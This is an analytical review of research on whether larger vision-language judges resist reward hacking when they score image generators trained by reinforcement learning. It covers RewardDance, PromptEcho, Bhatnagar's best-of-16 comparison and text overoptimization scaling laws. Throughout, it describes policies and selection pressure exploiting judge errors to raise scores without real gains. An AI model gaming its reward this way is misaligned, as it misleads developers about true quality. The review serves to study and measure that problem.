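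Every negative example in the critic's training data pairs a good picture with a wrong prompt. A policy could exploit a different kind of error, such as drawing one giraffe with two heads for the prompt "two giraffes". Khan and colleagues manually removed pictures with visible artifacts from the data, so the critic had no chance to learn that such a picture should fail.

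## Do stronger judges resist exploitation better?

A developer whose image generator has learned to fool its judge can switch to a larger judge. The larger judge may be better in any of three ways, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others. It may agree with people more often on ordinary pictures, produce a better generator when its score is the reward, or stay accurate while training pushes its score up.

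Let *J* be the share of a policy's pictures that the judge accepts and *H* the share that people would accept. A better training result means a higher *H* at the end. Resistance to exploitation means that *J* − *H* grows little during training. Suppose there is no gap at the start of training with either of two judges. Training with the smaller judge ends with *J* at 85% and *H* at 70%, and training with the larger one ends with *J* at 99% and *H* at 80%. The larger judge produced the better generator, but the policy exploited it more, with a gap of 19 points instead of 15.

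### Larger judges, better generators

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, trained judges with 1 to 26 billion parameters and used each one as a reward. The judge receives a new picture, a reference picture for the same prompt, and instructions to compare objects, lettering, style and surroundings. The reward is the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether the new picture is better:

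$$r = P(\text{Yes} \mid x_{\text{new}}, x_{\text{ref}}, \text{prompt}, \text{instructions})$$

Before training, the generator draws several pictures for each prompt, and the judge picks the best as references. Training then follows the gradient of the reward.

People checked whether the trained generators' pictures contained the key elements of 240 prompts, for a score out of 100. The table also shows how often each judge agreed with human preferences on more than 4,000 pairs of pictures outside its training data.

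| Judge | Agreement on outside pairs | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2B | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4B | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8B | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26B | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Larger judges clearly gave better results on Seedream, a generator made by the researchers' company, ByteDance. On FLUX, the smallest judge produced more than half of the largest judge's gain. Wu and colleagues report no margins of error, and with 240 prompts, differences of a point or less mean little.

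Accuracy on ordinary pictures only partly predicted these results. The 4B and 8B judges were equally accurate on the outside pairs, but Seedream scored two points higher with the 8B judge. On pairs held out from the judges' training data, the 4B judge was less accurate than the 2B judge (65% against 69%), yet Seedream scored four points higher with the 4B judge.

Some of the improvement came from changes other than size. Many earlier judges used a regression head, an added layer that outputs a score directly. Replacing this with the probability of "yes" in an 8B judge raised the human score from 70.8 to 71.6 on FLUX and from 80.7 to 81.0 on Seedream. Adding a reference picture raised the scores to 73.0 and 81.6. Training the judge on written explanations then raised Seedream's score to 83.6, almost as high as with the 26B judge. The choice of references mattered about as much, with Seedream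 scoring 83.6 when the judge used the two best of 16 pictures and 80.6 when it used the two worst.

### Does a wide spread of rewards show resistance?

Wu and colleagues conclude that large judges also resist reward hacking, based on the variance of rewards within windows of 1,000 training steps. Late in training, rewards from the 1B and 2B judges settled into a narrow range, while those from the 26B judge stayed spread out. The researchers interpret a narrow range as a sign that the policy has collapsed into drawing uniform, high-scoring pictures.

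Rewards collected over many prompts can vary for two reasons:

$$\text{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_c[\text{Var}(r \mid c)] + \text{Var}_c(\mathbb{E}[r \mid c])$$

The first term measures how much scores vary among pictures for the same prompt *c*, and the second measures how much they vary between prompts. Suppose a collapsed generator draws one fixed picture for each prompt, and the judge gives 0.9 to half of these pictures and 0.3 to the other half. The variance is 0.09, even though the pictures for any one prompt are identical. If another generator draws varied, correct pictures that all score 0.9, the variance is zero.

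The spread also depends on how lenient the judge is, because scores can vary more under a stricter judge. If a judge gives every picture at least 0.9, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.05, however good or bad the pictures are.

Strictness could also explain the better training results. A probability *p* responds to a small change in the judge's underlying score in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 when *p* is 0.6 but 0.02 when *p* is 0.98. A generator that satisfies a lenient judge early therefore has little left to learn from it. A stricter judge still provides a useful gradient, which helps training but doesn't make its verdicts harder to exploit.

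The human scores are better evidence than the variance, because a policy that had only learned to raise its judge's score would not have gained 10.7 points with people. But they give *H* for each trained generator without the matching *J*, and they don't show how either changed during training. Even the 1B judge improved both generators, so the scores show that small judges helped less but don't show that policies exploited them more. They also cover only the key elements of the prompt, so they would not reveal a loss of realism or variety.

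### A larger judge that "recites" the prompt

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, compared two sizes of an off-the-shelf model, Qwen3-VL, that they had not trained as a judge. The model receives the picture and the instruction "Describe this image in detail." Instead of letting it write a description, the program measures how probable the model finds the original prompt as the answer:

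$$R = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t=1}^{|c|} \log p(c_t \mid c_{<t}, x, q)$$

Here *x* is the picture, *q* the instruction, $c_t$ the *t*-th word of the prompt, and $c_{<t}$ the words before it. (The model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Suppose that, given a correct picture of "four brown monkeys", the model assigns the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, for a reward of −0.34. If the picture shows three monkeys and the probability of "four" drops to 0.1, the reward falls to −0.88.

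In a 200-word prompt, the same error would lower the reward by only about 0.008 because the formula averages over all the words. Text in the picture might also raise the probability of "four", much as it misled the captioning judge in the turtle experiment, but the researchers report no test of this.

They trained the generator Z-Image once with the 8B model as judge and once with the 32B model. For the first row of the table, Gemini 3 Flash compared the trained generator's pictures with the original's on 2,000 detailed prompts. The net win rate is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

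| Test | Before | 8B judge | 32B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net win rate | | +18.3 | +26.8 |
| GenEval | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| DPG-Bench | 86.90 | 87.15 | 87.92 |
| TIIF-Bench, short prompts | 84.91 | 89.08 | 88.50 |
| TIIF-Bench, long prompts | 83.16 | 87.69 | 88.94 |

The 32B judge did better on four of the five measures. GenEval relies on a detector, so the gain on it is unlikely to come from a quirk that Qwen and Gemini share.

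The 32B judge also had the advantage of having written the training prompts, by describing about 100,000 pictures in response to the same instruction. Liu and colleagues chose this arrangement because models phrase descriptions differently. The 8B judge had to score another model's phrasing, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of having written the prompts.

How the researchers used the judge mattered more than its size. When the same 32B model wrote a rating instead, the trained generator lost slightly more comparisons than it won, for a net win rate of −3.3 points, and its GenEval score reached only 0.76. The ratings were often identical for every picture in a group, which gave the generator nothing to learn from that group. An 8B judge with a finely graded reward was much more useful than a 32B judge with a coarse one.

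*PromptEcho* supports the view that larger judges give better training results, but it has no human ratings and doesn't compare the judge's score with an outside measure as training proceeds. It therefore provides little evidence about whether larger judges resist exploitation better.

*RewardFlow* (Susladkar, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence from image editing. Its method leaves the generator unchanged and steers each picture with several rewards, one of which comes from a vision-language model's answer to a question about the edit. The edited area's score for matching the instruction was 27.6 with a 3B judge, 28.8 with an 8B judge and 29.0 with a 34B judge. The researchers credit the 34B model with the main improvement, but most of the gain came from moving to the 8B model. The 34B model also did worse than the 8B model on three of five measures of how well the rest of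 the picture was preserved. The three judges came from different generations or families of models, and no generator was trained on their rewards, so the comparison can't show whether training would lead to a lasting exploit.

### Sixteen ordinary pictures or one trained picture?

Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, comes closer to testing judges under pressure, although the study began with a different question. Bhatnagar compares reinforcement learning (RL) with best-of-*N* selection and asks how many ordinary pictures one RL picture is worth:

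$$N^\star = \min\{N \ge 1 : A(N) \ge a_{\text{RL}}\}$$

$A(N)$ is the share of prompts for which the best of *N* pictures from the original generator is correct, and $a_{\text{RL}}$ is the share for which a single picture from the RL-trained generator is correct.

The original generator was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The RL version was the public Flow-GRPO model, which was trained on the GenEval reward with a small KL penalty. The 398 new prompts followed GenEval's templates but contained harder combinations or objects that the reward's detector can't recognize. Of these, 79 specified a position, as in "a crown right of a sunflower".

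The vision-language model InternVL3.5-8B answered one yes/no question about each of 16 pictures and picked the one with the highest probability of "yes". Two other systems then judged that picture. Qwen3-VL-8B answered separate questions about objects, counts, colours and positions, and the other system combined the OWLv2 detector with GenEval's rules and colour classifier.

In the main test, which Bhatnagar fixed in advance, a picture counted as correct only if both judges accepted it. Best-of-16 was correct for 58.8% of prompts and a single RL picture for 68.0%. RL led by 9.6 points under the detector alone, but best-of-16 led by 2.0 points under Qwen alone.

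People then labelled one selected picture and one RL picture for each prompt, without seeing which model had drawn each one. RL came out 5.5 points ahead, and 6.5 points ahead in a second check that used a new sample of pictures and a plan written beforehand. Most pictures had only one label, but in the second check two people labelled the same 133 pictures and agreed on 130.

Nearly all of RL's lead came from prompts that specified a position. People put RL ahead on these prompts by 37 points in the first check and 39 in the second. On the other prompts, the selected pictures were about two points ahead, which is within the margin of error.

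A third check replaced the automatic picker with people, who looked through up to eight ordinary pictures for each prompt until they found a correct one. For prompts that didn't specify a position, three ordinary pictures were enough to match one RL picture. For prompts that did, eight ordinary pictures included a correct one 52% of the time, while a single RL picture was correct 92% of the time. Searching one prompt's pictures in a row may have made people slightly more lenient, but that can't explain the 40-point difference.

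Some prompts were nearly impossible for the original generator. In up to 128 attempts, the RL model solved 20 prompts that the original never solved, and the original solved three that the RL model didn't. With 1,024 attempts, the original solved 10 of those 20. Best-of-16 uses about 16 times as much compute per prompt, so the RL model makes up for every 1,000 GPU-hours of training after roughly 134,000 prompts.

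### Why the vision-language judge missed the gap

Keeping the best of 16 pictures puts mild optimisation pressure on the picker. If each wrong picture has a 5% chance of fooling the picker, a set of 16 wrong pictures has a 56% chance of containing at least one that does, and the picker will tend to choose that one. A judge that makes similar mistakes will also accept the picture, even though the judge was not used to select it.

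Bhatnagar tested this explanation by having two more vision-language models judge the pictures from both human checks. Idefics3-8B comes from a different family than the original judge, and Qwen3-VL-32B is a larger version of it. Each cell below gives the result for the first check, then the second. A negative gap means RL is ahead.

| Judge | Gap (points) | Wrong selected pictures accepted | Wrong RL pictures accepted |
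|---|---|---|---|
| People | −5.5, −6.5 | | |
| Detector | −10.8, −10.3 | 13.6%, 16.5% | 9.4%, 6.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.5, +3.5 | 34.7%, 40.9% | 18.8%, 6.7% |
| Idefics3-8B | −3.8, −0.8 | 32.2%, 35.7% | 17.7%, 10.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −1.5, −0.8 | 33.1%, 35.7% | 14.6%, 7.9% |

All three vision-language judges accepted about a third or more of the selected pictures that were wrong, but far fewer of the wrong RL pictures. Using a judge four times larger barely helped.

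Selection may not explain all of this, because the two sets of wrong pictures contain different mistakes. In the first check, about a third of the wrong selected pictures came from position prompts, compared with about a ninth of the wrong RL pictures. If vision-language judges are worse at checking positions than at counting, they would accept more of the selected pictures even without optimisation pressure. Comparing wrong selected pictures with wrong random pictures for the same prompts would separate the two causes.

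### How much did the larger judge recover?

Averaged over the two checks, Qwen3-VL-8B understated RL's lead by 8.0 points and Qwen3-VL-32B by 4.9, so the larger judge's error was about two fifths smaller. Idefics3-8B did slightly better, at about 3.8 points, though it is no larger than the original judge.

The larger judge's improvement came mostly from rejecting more correct pictures rather than catching more wrong ones. Converting the published percentages into counts gives 233 wrong selected pictures across the two checks, including some that appeared in both. The 8B judge accepted 88 of them and the 32B judge accepted 80. But the 32B judge also rejected 22 more selected pictures that people had called correct than the 8B judge did. Those mistakes also lowered the best-of-16 score, which moved the gap closer to the human figure.

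Overall, the larger judge agreed with people on 1,401 of 1,592 verdicts, and the smaller one on 1,414. The difference is too small to show that the larger judge was worse, but there is no sign that it was better on these pictures.

It wrongly rejected a larger share of the correct selected pictures than of the correct RL pictures. The gap was about eight percentage points on prompts that named colours, but only one to two points on other prompts. The 8B judge treated the two sets almost equally on both kinds of prompt.

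On position prompts, people put RL ahead by 37 and 39 points in the two checks (29 and 31 prompts), while the 8B judge put it ahead by only 6.3 and 10.1 points (5 and 8 prompts). Idefics3-8B gave RL a lead of 16.5 points in both checks, less than half the lead people gave it.

The overall results roughly limit how much the larger Qwen judge could have improved on position prompts. Compared with the 8B judge, it shifted the total in RL's favour by 8 prompts in the first check and 17 in the second. If that whole shift came from position prompts and the other results stayed the same, it would have recovered a third of the missing lead in the first check and about three quarters in the second. The true shares are probably lower, because much of the shift came from wrongly rejecting correct pictures, mostly on prompts that named colours, though 60 of the 79 position prompts also named colours.

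A larger picker seemed to help more than a larger judge. In the second check, people accepted 75.4% of the pictures chosen by a 38B version of the picker, compared with 71.1% for the 8B version. Part of this gain may be luck, since the improvement over all possible draws of 16 pictures was less than one point on the automatic judges' scores. Qwen3-VL-8B's scores were just as inaccurate for the larger picker's choices, placing them 7.3 points ahead of RL when people's ratings placed them 2.3 points behind.

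### The detector made the opposite mistake

The detector judge overstated RL's lead by an average of 4.5 points. It accepted about 88% of the correct RL pictures and 77% of the correct selected pictures, mainly because its colour check rejected more of the selected ones. GenEval's own reward was more uneven. On prompts with objects it can recognise, it put RL ahead by 16.7 and 14.7 points, compared with 5.8 and 7.0 in human judgements.

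One possible cause is that RL had taught the generator to draw colours that this kind of check recognises easily. Replacing the colour classifier with one from elsewhere reduced the unevenness but didn't remove it, so the generator hadn't merely adapted to one classifier's quirks. Vision-language judges rated the best-of-16 pictures higher, while detectors favoured the RL pictures. In each case, the judge resembled the system used to select the pictures or reward the generator. In this comparison, the kind of judge mattered more than its size.

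The human labels also help show how much of Flow-GRPO's improvement was real. In the third check, people accepted 58.0% of the original generator's pictures (one per prompt) and 79.1% of the RL pictures. On position prompts, the share they accepted rose from 26.6% to 92.4%. False passes were rare, even when GenEval's training reward was the judge. On prompts with objects it can recognize, people rejected only 8 of the 151 RL pictures the reward accepted in the first check and 3 of the 146 it accepted in the second.

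This is good evidence that Flow-GRPO did not reach its high score mainly by fooling the detector. However, the labels cover only how well the pictures match the prompt, and only for a run with a KL penalty. The RL pictures had about the same aesthetic score as the original generator's but were less varied. By one measure, 32 pictures for the same prompt amounted to 3.1 clearly different ones after RL, down from 4.3.

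### Does the judge need to be stronger than the policy?

A judge might resist exploitation because it is good at judging, or because it is much more capable than the generator it scores. If the gap in capability matters, developers will need a stronger judge each time they improve the generator.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this question in text, using a large reward model as a stand-in for people and training smaller reward models to imitate it. Optimising text against larger imitations led to higher scores from the stand-in. Making the policy, the model that writes the text, five times larger barely changed the gap between the imitation's score and the stand-in's. In that experiment, the judge's ability mattered more than its advantage over the policy.

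Wu and colleagues' results weakly suggest that the judge's lead over the generator matters. Replacing the 8B judge with the 26B one raised the human score of the full Seedream generator by 3.2 points, and that of a version with about a fifth of the parameters by 1.8 points. The smaller judge may already have been good enough for the smaller generator, but that generator may also have been less able to use better feedback.

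The text result may not apply to pictures. A text policy and its judge are often the same kind of model, so their sizes can be roughly compared, but an image generator's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard its pictures are to judge. Many mistakes in judging pictures also come from perception, and extra parameters may improve a model's language more than its perception. The general models from OpenAI and Google that overlooked malformed letters were large. The text experiment also used a model in place of people, so it could not reveal errors that people would notice but both models share.

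### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

Testing whether stronger judges resist exploitation better would require several judges that differ only in size, with the same training data, the same question and the same way of turning the answer into a score. The training prompts should not come from these judges or related models. The experiment would use each judge to train copies of the same generator over several runs, with the same algorithm and KL penalty. The rewards would need a common scale, so that a judge didn't change the generator more just because its scores were more widely spread.

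At several points in each run, people who didn't know which judge supplied the reward would label how well the pictures matched the prompt and, separately, their defects and variety. They would need to check both accepted and rejected pictures, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out in the totals, as they did for Qwen3-VL-32B.

The comparison should match generators that have moved equally far from the original, because a judge whose generator learns more slowly might otherwise look more resistant. Repeating it with a weaker and a stronger generator would show whether resistance depends on the judge's ability or on its lead over the generator. Training would have to continue until at least one judge's score kept rising while the human score levelled off or fell. If this happened at about the same distance from the original generator for every size of judge, larger judges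 would not be more resistant, even if they produced better generators along the way.
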